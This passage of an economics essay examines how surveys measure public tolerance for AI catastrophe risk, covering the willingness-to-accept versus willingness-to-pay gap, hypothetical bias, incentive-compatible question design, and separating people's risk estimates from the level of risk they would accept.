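Experiments suggest that people's starting point affects the value they put on a good. In a typical experiment, some people receive a coffee mug and name their selling price, while others say what they would pay for one. The sellers usually name a much higher price. In *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (1999; final version 2002), Horowitz and McConnell collected 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. On average, willingness to accept (WTA) was about seven times willingness to pay (WTP).

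A few extreme results raised that average a lot, and the median ratio was only 2.6. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014) later reviewed 76 studies and used geometric means, which are less affected by extreme ratios. Hammitt presents their results in *Valuing Health Risks*.

| Type of good | Horowitz and McConnell, mean WTA / WTP | Tunçel and Hammitt, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental goods | Included in the next row | 6.2 |
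| Other public and non-market goods | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| Health and safety | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Lotteries | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| All goods | 7.2 | 3.3 |

In both reviews, the gap is widest for goods that people don't normally buy and sell. Protection from an AI catastrophe is both a public good and a matter of safety, so we should expect a large gap there too.

The health and safety ratios may even be too low. Horowitz and McConnell left out a safety survey in which 81% of people would not accept the trade on any terms, because a refusal gives no amount to average. They also dropped the highest ratio they found, 2,858, which came from the first round of an experiment with food that might carry salmonella.

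Standard theory explains almost none of this gap when the risk is small. The woman's ratio at a 0.01% risk is barely above one, while the reviews found averages of five and ten for health and safety. The usual explanation is loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Loss aversion would produce the endowment effect, in which people value something more once they own it, because selling a mug, for example, feels like a loss and buying one feels like a gain.

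Loss aversion would also make p* depend on the starting point. In the earlier illustration, AI makes people 50 times richer and γ is 2, so p* is 9%. Suppose a person counts every loss double. If she starts without AI, dying is the loss, and her p* falls to about 5%. If she starts with AI, giving up the wealth is the loss, and her p* rises to about 16%. She would therefore vote against building an AI with a 10% risk, but she would also vote against switching it off if it already existed.

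Poor experimental design doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. Horowitz and McConnell found no significant difference between real and hypothetical payments, and the gap was wider when people had a financial reason to answer truthfully. Students, the usual subjects of such experiments, showed smaller gaps than the general public. Practice narrowed the gap in some experiments but not in others.

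The procedure can still matter a great deal. Plott and Zeiler (2005) eliminated the gap for mugs by training people carefully in how the experiment worked. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay—Willingness to Accept Gap*, confirmed that result but found that, under the same procedures, the gap persisted for lotteries, which are much more like an AI gamble than mugs are.

### Do the two figures measure one preference?

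People who offer more for a thing show little tendency to demand more to part with it, though they should if WTP and WTA reflected the same preference. Two studies in Horowitz and McConnell's review found correlations between the two of 0.35 and 0.24. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 American adults about lotteries with real payments and found a weak correlation at best. Their earlier survey of 3,000 adults, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, found a slightly negative correlation.

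Each measure was fairly stable over time and correlated with other aspects of people's attitudes to risk, so the answers were not just noise. But the size of a person's gap had little to do with how loss-averse they were in other gambles, which is a problem for the usual explanation that loss aversion causes the gap. Loss aversion may work differently for things people own, or something else may cause much of the gap, such as a habit of trying to buy low and sell high.

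Researchers therefore can't ask what someone would pay for AI safety, multiply by three or five, and treat the result as the compensation she would demand. Even if the ratio is right on average, it might be badly wrong for most people. But these surveys used lotteries over modest sums, and two measures that barely correlate for a small lottery might correlate strongly when a person's life is at stake.

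Job choices depend much less on starting points. *Reference-Dependence Effects in Benefit Assessment* (Viscusi 2015) reports no significant effect of this kind in labour-market estimates of the value of a statistical life. This offers some reassurance about using those estimates in models such as Jones's. But the result concerns small risks and people who have some practice in choosing jobs.

Viscusi also points out that cost and risk each have a starting point, which makes four possible measures instead of two. Many people may now see AI in a way that fits neither WTA nor WTP neatly. They think the danger is already here because companies are building the technology, but they don't yet feel that the promised cures and wealth are theirs. For them, more safety would be a gain, and giving up the benefits would only be a missed gain. Neither is a loss that counts double, so the person in the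 illustration would be back at 9%.

### Who is entitled to what

Under Carson's rule, whether to measure willingness to pay (WTP) or willingness to accept (WTA) depends on who holds the relevant right. For AI, who holds that right is a matter of moral and political dispute.

The argument for WTA is that people have a right not to have others gamble with their lives. A company that wants to store explosives beside a village can't fairly ask the villagers what they would pay it to go elsewhere. Using WTP would also make protection depend on wealth. If the woman in the example had $100,000 instead of $1 million, she would pay about $54,000 to remove a 10% risk, a twelfth as much, even though the utility she places on her life would be only 23% lower.

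Linnerooth adds that taking away someone's chance of survival is morally different from failing to improve it. In 1982, she described a similar distinction in American law. Courts required an individual decision before the state could execute anyone, but the constitution did not oblige the government to pay for treatment that would keep a haemophiliac alive. On this view, building a dangerous AI needs a stronger justification than delaying a useful one.

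Those who favour WTP reply that the world without advanced AI isn't safe either. A man with an incurable cancer may see AI medicine as his only chance, and halting development would take that chance away. More than a billion people already use AI and could lose benefits they now have. If people are entitled to AI's benefits, the right question is how much of them they would give up for more safety.

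Sunstein also argues for WTP in cases where the people a rule protects bear its whole cost. Forcing them to buy protection that they don't think is worth the price does them little good. A pause in AI development partly fits, since it would make everyone safer but also make everyone wait for AI's benefits. But the cancer patient would lose far more by waiting than a healthy 20-year-old would. Sunstein makes an exception for people who lack information or misjudge the risk, which could include most of the public in the case of AI.

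A common objection to WTA is that it gives everyone a veto, because if one person would refuse every sum, no benefit to others could make up for it. In *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) argues that a project is good if the winners can fully compensate the losers and do, but that it may still be good if they can't, because great benefits to millions can outweigh a harm that money can't repair. He compares money to roses, which can't compensate anyone for a major loss either, though nobody would conclude that every major loss is infinitely bad.

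Even if no finite payment would persuade people to accept AI risk (an infinite WTA), that would not prove that building AI is wrong. But Broome's argument does not help developers who hope to justify the risk by sharing the wealth. He objects to paying people for a small risk of death when some of them will certainly die, and imagines that a computer has already sealed the victims' names in a box. The payments can be small only because nobody has opened the box and learned who will die. In an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, the victims would be known without a list. The promise of wealth can make that risk attractive beforehand, but the payments could not compensate anyone if the catastrophe happened.

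The case for WTA seems stronger for AI systems that could cause extinction and don't yet exist, because people have a firmer claim to their lives than to a cure that nobody has invented. For systems already in wide use, the case for WTP is better, because withdrawing them would take away something people have. When the people who would bear the risk aren't the ones who would benefit, Hammitt thinks it more useful to ask directly whether the benefits to some justify the harm to others than to argue about which measure to use.

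### The starting point hidden in a survey question

Most surveys about AI have an unstated starting point. In the question "Would you accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for 20 more years of life?", the respondent starts in a safe world and is offered compensation for accepting risk, so the question measures willingness to accept (WTA). The online vote on superintelligence also starts from a safe world, because superintelligence is built only if a majority votes yes. A question about pausing seems to start with development under way and to ask what people would give up for safety, so it measures willingness to pay (WTP).

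The Australian survey asked about willingness to accept risk in its 1% gamble and willingness to pay to avoid risk in its question about a ten-year delay. If loss aversion had shaped the answers, people should have been more cautious about the gamble and less willing to delay, yet 80% supported the delay.

Few respondents probably thought of the benefits of advanced AI as something they already had. Someone who starts from the world as it is today would see a pause as keeping what she has and pressing ahead as the change. An AI researcher, or a patient waiting for a new drug, may see the pause as the change. Respondents can therefore read the same poll question from opposite starting points, and the pollster won't know which one each person used.

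Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith observe that more and more policy problems seem to call for willingness-to-accept (WTA) questions, but that most survey researchers are reluctant to ask them because they doubt the answers are reliable. If the public is entitled to safety, asking instead what people would pay to avoid the risk would replace the compensation they are owed with the smaller sum they could afford, and make the risk look more acceptable than it is.

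Researchers could measure the effect of the starting point by presenting the same choice about AI in three ways. One random group would decide whether to build AI with a 1% risk of extinction, and another would decide whether to keep an existing AI with the same risk. A third would choose between two imaginary planets, one with the AI and one without, neither of which is their home. If 50% chose AI when it had to be built and 70% when it already existed, the 20-point difference would come from the starting point. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show which group's answers were closer to a choice with no starting point.

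## Whether people would choose the same if the choice were real

A survey respondent who turns down a 1% risk of AI catastrophe doesn't lose 20 years of life, and one who accepts it faces no added danger. Either might choose differently if the answer took effect. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real.

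Researchers measure the gap between hypothetical and real choices by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when they can really buy it. List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 such experiments in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three. Newer reviews find a smaller gap. Penn and Hu (2018) covered 131 studies in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, and Crane (2018) reports in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* that stated spending in those studies was on average about twice real spending. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* also gives a factor of two, based on 462 observations from 87 studies.

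The gap between stated and real amounts varies widely across studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that measured both amounts in the same way, which left 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of stated to real amounts was 2.6, but the median was 1.35, and the ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25. Goods in this field of research include hunting permits, baseball cards, an electric juicer and pints of strawberries, for which one study found no gap.

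The gap between what people said they would pay and what they actually paid grew with the stated amount. Murphy and colleagues' model predicts almost no gap at $10 and a factor of two at about $33. Part of this pattern may be automatic, because inflated answers raise both the stated amount and its ratio to the real one. The median stated amount was about $7 and the highest was $301, so these results are a poor guide to what people would pay for AI safety.

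If people overstate what they would pay for safety, surveys about money will make them look more cautious than they are. But the Australian gamble didn't involve payment, and it isn't clear which way the answers to it would err. People may overstate their caution, because refusing a hypothetical offer has no consequences and may feel responsible. Someone who could really have another 20 years might find it much harder to refuse. However, accepting has no consequences either, and someone who accepts a 1% risk in a survey might change their mind if a company were about to switch the system on.

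### When the truth is the best answer

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, argue that economists should ask whether a survey has consequences for the respondent. A question is consequential if the respondent cares about the outcome and believes her answer may influence it. She then has a reason to give whichever answer helps her most, as a voter does. If her answer can't affect anything, every answer leaves her equally well off, so economic theory can't predict what she will say.

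The most helpful answer is not always the true one. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, prove that honesty is the best policy if four conditions hold:

- respondents care about the outcome;
- the authority can make them pay;
- the question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project; and
- more yes votes never make the project less likely, and sometimes make it more likely.

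The proof is short. Suppose that voting yes instead of no raises the chance of the project by d. The change in the respondent's expected utility is

d × [U(project) − U(no project)]

Since d can't be negative, a yes helps her only if she prefers having the project, whatever other people say. Suppose an AI safety programme is worth $800 to her and would cost her $500, a net benefit of $300. If her yes raises its chances by one in a million, saying yes is worth 0.03 cents to her. A small influence therefore gives her a reason to answer truthfully, as a large one does, although 0.03 cents may not make her think very hard.

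Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, tested this at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona. Groups voted on whether to buy ticket stubs from the game in which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. broke the record for consecutive games played. If the majority said yes, everyone in the group had to buy one. The researchers varied the probability that the vote would be binding. In theory, the share of yes votes should be the same at any probability above zero, but could differ at zero. They report that the results fit the theory.

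An earlier experiment found that support fell as a vote became more likely to be binding. Its participants, who were in Atlanta, voted on providing information booklets to poor people in New Mexico. Carson and colleagues suggest that the participants may have expected someone else to pay for the booklets. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that a researcher can break the conditions without noticing.

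### Questions that reward a false answer

An open-ended question such as "What is the most you would pay?" breaks the third condition. The woman who values the programme at $800 and expects to pay $500 should name a very large sum if she thinks the government will add up everyone's answers and compare the total with the cost. If she thinks it will charge people based on their answers, she should say about $500. Someone who values the programme at $300 should say zero, because any higher answer makes an unwelcome bill more likely. Carson, Groves and the economist Mark Machina set out this reasoning in a draft printed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), and think it helps explain why open-ended surveys produce so many zeros.

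Asking people outright for their p* creates a similar problem, because they may have a reason to understate it, just as a buyer has a reason to hide the highest price she would pay. For someone with a p* of 5%, the benefits of an AI that carries a 5% risk only just offset that risk. If she thinks her answer may become a legal limit, she has a reason to name a lower figure, in the hope that developers will make AI safer and still deliver the benefits.

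To learn more from each person, researchers often ask a second yes-or-no question, with a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no. But the new price can lead people to think the first one wasn't fixed. Someone who refused to pay $500 and is then offered $250 may refuse again in the hope of $100, while someone who accepted $500 has little reason to agree to $1,000 for the same thing. According to the draft, estimates based on both answers tend to be lower than those based on the first alone. In a survey about AI, a respondent who turned down a 1% risk and was then offered the same benefits at 0.1% might suspect that a still safer design exists and hold out for it, which would make her p* look lower than it is.

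Offering several policies can also give people a reason to misreport their first choice, as an election with three candidates can. A respondent who wants AI development to stop, but thinks a stop has no chance, may choose a slowdown to prevent something worse. Some of the 47% who chose slowing down in Quinnipiac's poll may have preferred a stop.

### Trees in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues tested the theory with 220 people in Quebec City, recruited through mailing lists. Each person voted yes or no on 12 projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of 10 to 75 Canadian dollars. For three of the four groups, the payments were real. If the votes led to one of the projects going ahead, everyone in the session paid and the organisers planted the trees.

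The three groups had different rules for turning votes into a decision, and one group learned its rule only after voting. The fourth group took an ordinary survey, with no payments. Everyone heard that policymakers would see the results.

The three paying groups valued the projects about equally, and the survey group valued them more highly. For three rows of trees along 600 metres of road, the survey group's average was C$60, 32% more than the C$45 average in the paying group with the clearest rule. Only one of the 55 people in the survey group said that thinking about how others might vote had affected an answer, so elaborate strategy seems rare.

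Participants also rated how far public authorities would take their choices into account. Thirty people in the survey group answered "moderately" or higher, and Vossler and colleagues could not detect a difference between the values of these 30 and those of the paying groups. This is encouraging, but a modest difference could easily go undetected with so few people, and those who expect the authorities to listen may differ from the rest in other ways. Vossler and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for hotly debated topics on which people have entrenched views or distrust policymakers' aims, and AI may well be such a topic.

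### Scripts, certainty scales and oaths

Researchers have several ways to reduce hypothetical bias. In a cheap-talk script, the interviewer warns respondents that people often say they would pay more than they really would, and asks them to avoid this. In a certainty follow-up, respondents rate how sure they are of their answers, and analysts typically count only the confident yes answers. In a consequentiality script, the interviewer stresses that the answers matter. Crane reports that, in Penn and Hu's review, cheap talk reduced the bias by 41%, certainty follow-ups by 99% and consequentiality scripts by 95%.

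The 99% figure is less useful for AI than it looks. If 60% of people say in a survey that they would pay and 40% actually pay, some cutoff on the certainty scale would probably reduce the 60% to 40%. But researchers need data on real payments to find that cutoff, and nobody can observe real choices about the AI gamble.

Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, object to cheap-talk scripts that accuse other respondents of lying. A respondent may conclude that the product disappointed people, or that many of them will avoid paying, and change her answer. Researchers who assume that lower values are more accurate will then count the script as a success. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, are more favourable, finding that the scripts work better when the good is public, when researchers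 also remind respondents of their budgets, and when hypothetical bias is large to begin with.

A cheap-talk script warns respondents about a particular mistake people make when answering hypothetical questions. To write one for the AI gamble, we would need to know whether people overstate their caution or their boldness, and we don't. It would be safer to ask them to imagine that the decision takes effect tonight and to consider both what they would lose by refusing and who might die if they accept. Some researchers ask respondents to swear to answer truthfully, which doesn't push them in either direction, but people can still be sincerely wrong about what they would choose.

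### Making an AI question consequential

No experimenter can make the AI gamble real, and telling respondents that politicians will read their answers could make those answers less truthful. Suppose a woman has a p* of 3% and thinks AI's actual risk is 10%. If a survey offers her AI at a 1% risk, her truthful answer is yes. But if she expects politicians to treat a yes as approval of AI at its actual risk, she should say no. With the same expectation, a man who has a p* of 0.5% and thinks the actual risk is 0.1% should say yes to the offer, although his truthful answer is no. In both cases the offer in the question differs from the policy that might follow, so the proof no longer applies.

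A law, a tax or a delay is more suitable, because the question can describe the same policy that legislators are considering. A government could ask a random sample to vote on a ten-year AI safety programme that would cost each taxpayer $500 a year and cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who values safety at the standard $10 million per statistical life should vote yes, because she would get $10,000 worth of safety for $5,000. The survey would measure WTP for safety, not p*, but a similar vote on a delay would put an upper limit on its supporters' p*, as explained earlier.

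Respondents would also have to believe the terms. A government can't force other countries to join a delay the way it can collect a tax. Respondents must also believe that no better offer will follow. In some American school districts, the board may propose a smaller tax if voters reject the first one, so voters who would prefer the smaller tax have a reason to reject the larger one, even if they would rather have it than nothing. Someone who supports a ten-year delay could likewise vote no in the hope of a five-year one.

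People who believe their answer counts may base it on different considerations. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (Zawojska and Krawczyk, 2026) cites recent work suggesting that respondents who feel responsible for a policy may consider its effects on others instead of their own preferences. This is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know each person's own p*, but a government deciding about a shared risk may want people to answer that way.

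Zawojska and Krawczyk tested choice-matching, a method that can reward honesty even when the policy is imaginary. In the design they adapted, respondents say what they would pay for the imaginary good and for a real good that is on sale. The researcher may then replace a person's offer for the real good with the offer of someone who gave a similar answer about the imaginary one. Honest respondents are more likely to be paired with people like themselves, whose offers would suit them. When they used it to value solar panels in Warsaw's public spaces, people stated higher amounts than in an ordinary survey. The usual assumption that lower values are more accurate may therefore be wrong for open-ended questions.

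In an AI version, respondents could state their p* and then divide a real $50 bonus between themselves and a charity working on AI safety. The method would reward honesty only if people with a similar p* tended to divide the money similarly. It is uncertain whether they would, since even the amount people will pay for a lottery barely correlates with the amount they will accept to sell it.

### What people's use of AI reveals

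Many people who say they fear AI still use it, which could suggest that they tolerate the risk. Economists usually trust behaviour more than words, and cancelling a subscription is an easy way to act on that fear.

But one person's use hardly changes a risk that everyone shares. Suppose AI is worth $100 a year to a woman, and that the risk of extinction would fall by one percentage point if all of its billion users gave it up. At $10 million per statistical life, that reduction would be worth $100,000 to her. If she alone gave AI up, she would lose $100 a year, and her share of the reduction would be worth a hundredth of a cent to her. She can therefore use AI every day and still vote for a law that makes everyone stop.

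This reply is weaker for someone who cares about strangers as much as herself. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, or about 0.08 for each of the billion users. Someone who believed that her own use would cause that many expected deaths ought to stop. But few users probably think in these terms, and losing one customer may not slow development at all. People who fear only later systems may also see today's products as harmless. Continued use is therefore weak evidence about anyone's p*.

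### Better evidence from behaviour

A binding referendum avoids this problem because the result applies to everyone. Carson and Groves point out that polls taken shortly before a referendum usually predict the result well, and that contingent valuation surveys also closely matched referendum results in the few direct comparisons. A referendum on a tax for AI safety would therefore be a good test of surveys on the subject. Before the vote, researchers could ask random groups about taxes of different sizes, including the one on the ballot. If survey support for that tax matched the result, the answers about the other taxes would be more credible.

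Donations are harder to interpret. A donor pays for her whole gift but gets only a tiny part of the added safety, so she has a reason to leave the giving to others. Carson and Groves expect real donations to fall short of what people think a cause is worth, and survey promises to exceed it, because a promise encourages the fundraisers without committing anyone to pay. If people promised $40 each to AI safety and gave $10, the true value would probably lie somewhere in between, and the small donations would not show that people tolerate the risk.

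An experiment with a binding group vote would prevent people from leaving the cost to others. Researchers could give 200 people $100 each and let them vote on whether everyone must give $50 of it to a research group working on AI safety. A second group could answer the same question in an ordinary survey, with no money changing hands. The difference between the two groups would measure hypothetical bias for AI safety itself, rather than for strawberries or trees. The vote could not be used to estimate a price for safety or a p*, because the $10,000 raised would reduce the risk by some tiny, unknown amount.

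## Separating what people fear from what they would tolerate

A person may oppose AI because she would tolerate very little risk, or because she thinks the risk is very large. If she is choosing between AI as she expects it to turn out and no AI, she should refuse AI whenever her p(doom), her probability of a catastrophe, is above her p*. A pollster who hears only her refusal knows which of the two numbers is larger, but not how large either is. Economists call this an identification problem, because many combinations of beliefs and preferences lead to the same answer.

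Suppose a woman has a p* of 1% and thinks the risk is 2%, while a man has a p* of 10% and thinks the risk is 20%. Both back a pause, even a permanent one. If new evidence convinces them both that the risk is 5%, only the man should stop backing a pause. A government that knew only that both backed a pause could not have predicted this.

Asking the two whether they would accept a safer AI doesn't tell them apart, because each thinks the risk is twice what they would accept. If engineers cut the risk by three-quarters, both should switch to supporting AI, and if they cut it by a quarter, neither should. To distinguish them, a pollster has to name a level of risk, such as 5%, or ask each of them how large they think the risk is.

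Going ahead with AI is as ambiguous as refusing it. Growiec and Prettner note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have estimated the risk at roughly 10% to 25% in interviews and kept building. This doesn't show that each man's p* is higher than his estimate, because a company that stops alone may hardly reduce the risk, just as one customer's boycott wouldn't. All three have also called for slower development, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

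### When people don't believe the stated risk

The Australian survey avoided part of this problem by stating the risk, but that works only if respondents accept the figure. The respondent described earlier privately believed the risk was 5% and gave that as much weight as the survey's 1%, so she acted on a risk of 3%. If her p* is 2%, she refuses, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it is below 1%.

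In general,

risk she acts on = w × stated risk + (1 − w) × her own estimate

where w is the weight she gives to the survey's figure. The table shows four people who all have a p* of 2% and a w of one half.

| Private estimate of the risk | Risk the person acts on when told 1% | Answer at 1% | Highest stated risk the person would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.55% | Accept | 3.9% |
| 1% | 1% | Accept | 3% |
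| 2.5% | 1.75% | Accept | 1.5% |
| 5% | 3% | Refuse | None |

A researcher who took these answers literally would report four different levels of tolerance. The woman who privately believes the risk is 5% would refuse even if told it was zero, because half of her own estimate is 2.5%, which is already more than she would accept. Her answers would look the same as those of someone who rejects any risk on principle.

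People may combine the two figures differently. If she multiplied them and took the square root, she would treat a stated risk of 1% as about 2.2%. She would still refuse, but would accept any stated risk below 0.8%. So researchers need to know how people combine the figures as well as how much weight they give to each.

For the half of Australians who refused a 1% risk, the error could go either way. If they all privately believed the risk was 5% and gave that belief and the survey's figure equal weight, their refusal shows only that their p* is below 3%. With the same weighting but a private belief of 0.1%, it shows that their p* is below 0.55%. If they ignored the survey's figure altogether, it shows only that their p* is below the risk they privately believed, which is all a poll on pausing would show.

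Some people will probably disbelieve a stated risk. In September 2026, 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Such distrust may lead people to think a stated risk is too low, but others may think it is too high. In the Public First poll for *Politico* that month, covered by The Express Tribune, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders issue warnings about human extinction as marketing, while about half thought the warnings were sincere.

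### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Most polls on the danger of AI measure how concerned people are. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September 2026, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News found earlier that month that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

How concerned people are about AI catastrophe is a poor measure of how likely they think it is. Rethink Priorities noted that respondents to a 2023 survey question about concern could take it to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.1% may still be very concerned because everyone would die. Her answer combines how likely she thinks extinction is with how much she wants to avoid it, and researchers need to measure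 these separately to compare them.

Party loyalty may affect these answers, as well as answers about the pace of AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same three years of AI progress, but they may have trusted different commentators about what it meant.

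In the *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults, conducted on 13–15 September, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. At least 15% of the sample therefore saw a moderate risk or worse but did not choose a pause. Some of them may have a high p*, but others may doubt that a pause would work or may be undecided, since about a fifth of the sample chose neither option.

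Yahoo and YouGov asked 1,770 adults in October 2025 how likely various outcomes were. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity. Many respondents probably used "somewhat likely" for anything they could imagine happening. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% must have called both likely. If "likely" did mean a probability above 50%, the people who thought AI likely to destroy humanity would need an extraordinarily high p* to want AI at all.

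For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, at Harvard University in March 2026. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. People who attend such a talk are not typical of the public, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

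The answers still show that beliefs can move quickly. The event lasted about an hour, and 60% of those who had heard only a little about the subject before it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether the audience would accept a given risk for AI's benefits. If support for a pause had risen after the talk, the most natural explanation would have been a higher p(doom) rather than a lower p*.

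AI researchers gave much lower figures, though their answers are now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, in which different random groups received three versions of a question about extinction or severe disempowerment. The median probability was 5% for "future AI advances" in general and 5% for advances within the next 100 years, but 10% for human inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the total.

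The median estimate of 5% doesn't seem to be due to AI safety enthusiasts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median as the full sample. Some researchers gave very large figures, which raised the average to 16.2% for the most general version of the question. Half of the researchers would have had to accept a risk of at least 5%, by their own estimates, to favour going ahead.

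Unlike the researchers' question, the Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. Suppose a man thinks there is a 70% chance that governments will slow AI down, leaving a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a 30% chance that they won't, leaving a 20% risk. His overall p(doom) is 7.4%. If his p* is 10%, he seems to find AI acceptable, but he should oppose unrestricted development because he thinks it carries a 20% risk. To compare people's p(doom) with their p*, researchers have to ask how dangerous AI would be under the policy they are voting on.

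### How the question changes the estimate

Asking for a number instead of a word also causes problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the risk of human extinction. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, asking for percentages. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

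| Outcome by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A person with a p* of 1% who held both beliefs about AI would refuse it based on one answer and accept it by a wide margin based on the other.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the odds format and how much from the examples. Several of the examples were very rare events, which may have anchored people to low numbers. Percentages may have pushed answers up, since people who think in whole numbers have no option between 0% and 1%. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group the same rare examples as percentages and another group more common examples as odds.

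AI Impacts doubts that this problem explains its results. A researcher who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. These are good reasons to think that the format affects experts less than the public, but they don't show how much less. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

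Format also affects how people read a risk that someone else states. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". More people might therefore refuse AI if its risk were stated as "1 in 100" than if it were stated as "1%". The same tendency could explain a small part of the graduates' answers, because someone who finds odds more alarming would choose longer odds to express the same feeling, but it can't plausibly explain a factor of 600,000. The paper recommends giving a probability in more than one format, which a survey on acceptable risk could easily do.

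Ranges are convenient but can be too wide to show whether a person's estimate is above or below their p*. The lowest range in the Harvard survey was "under 5%", so a person who believed 0.001% and one who believed 4% would have chosen the same answer. If both had a p* of 1%, the first should accept AI and the second should refuse it. The ranges may also have made high estimates seem normal, because five of the seven covered probabilities above 20%.

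Estimates of the risk also depend on the time horizon. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of American adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. When YouGov asked earlier without specifying a period, 44% called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. Hadshar, who wrote about the 2022 tournament with the institute, reports that the median expert estimate of extinction from AI was 0.02% for the nearest date and 3% for 2100.

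A later project by the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Over 1,000 years, and for a broader set of disasters that included the loss of half the world's population, the figures were 40% and 30%. A sceptic with a p* of 5% would accept AI if she thought only about this century but might refuse if she counted the next thousand years. If a survey question gives a 1% risk without a time period, respondents have to choose one.

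### Designs that separate belief from tolerance

The simplest design is the split sample described earlier, which randomly assigns the risk each person reads about. Private beliefs should then be about the same in every group, so they can't explain differences in acceptance. But to estimate p* from the results, researchers must assume that people fully believe the stated risk. If everyone privately believed the risk was 4% and averaged that with the stated risk, they would respond to stated risks of 1% and 10% as if they were 2.5% and 7%. Researchers would think they had measured how many people have a p* between 1% and 10%, when they had measured how many have one between 2.5% and 7%. The design's main drawback is that it needs a large sample.

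Researchers can correct for this by also asking people for their own estimate of the risk and modelling how both figures affect acceptance. Suppose acceptance falls by six percentage points when the stated risk rises by one point, and by two points when a person's own estimate is one point higher. People then seem to give the stated risk three times as much weight as their own estimate, or 75% of the total. Researchers could use that weight to calculate the risk each person acted on.

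But the private estimates were not randomly assigned. Someone who dislikes AI may give a high p(doom) and also value AI's benefits less, which lowers their p*. The model would then attribute some of the effect of their preferences to their belief. Rethink Priorities faced this problem when it found more support for a pause among people who expected extinction. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* measured likelihood and severity separately for 18 risks, but American voters rated the risks as both more likely and more severe than AI experts did. Either difference could explain why the voters wanted slower progress.

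An information experiment could change people's beliefs without relying on their existing attitudes. One random group could read that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and another that experts put it at 3%. Both figures are real, so the researchers would not have to deceive anyone. If the second group had a higher p(doom) and accepted AI less often, the difference in acceptance would show how strongly beliefs affect choices. This assumes that the information changes only beliefs about likelihood, without making extinction more vivid or experts seem less trustworthy. The experiment would also need a large sample, because a single sentence may change beliefs very little, and people with firm views might not change theirs at all. The 22 forecasters each spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and their two groups barely converged.

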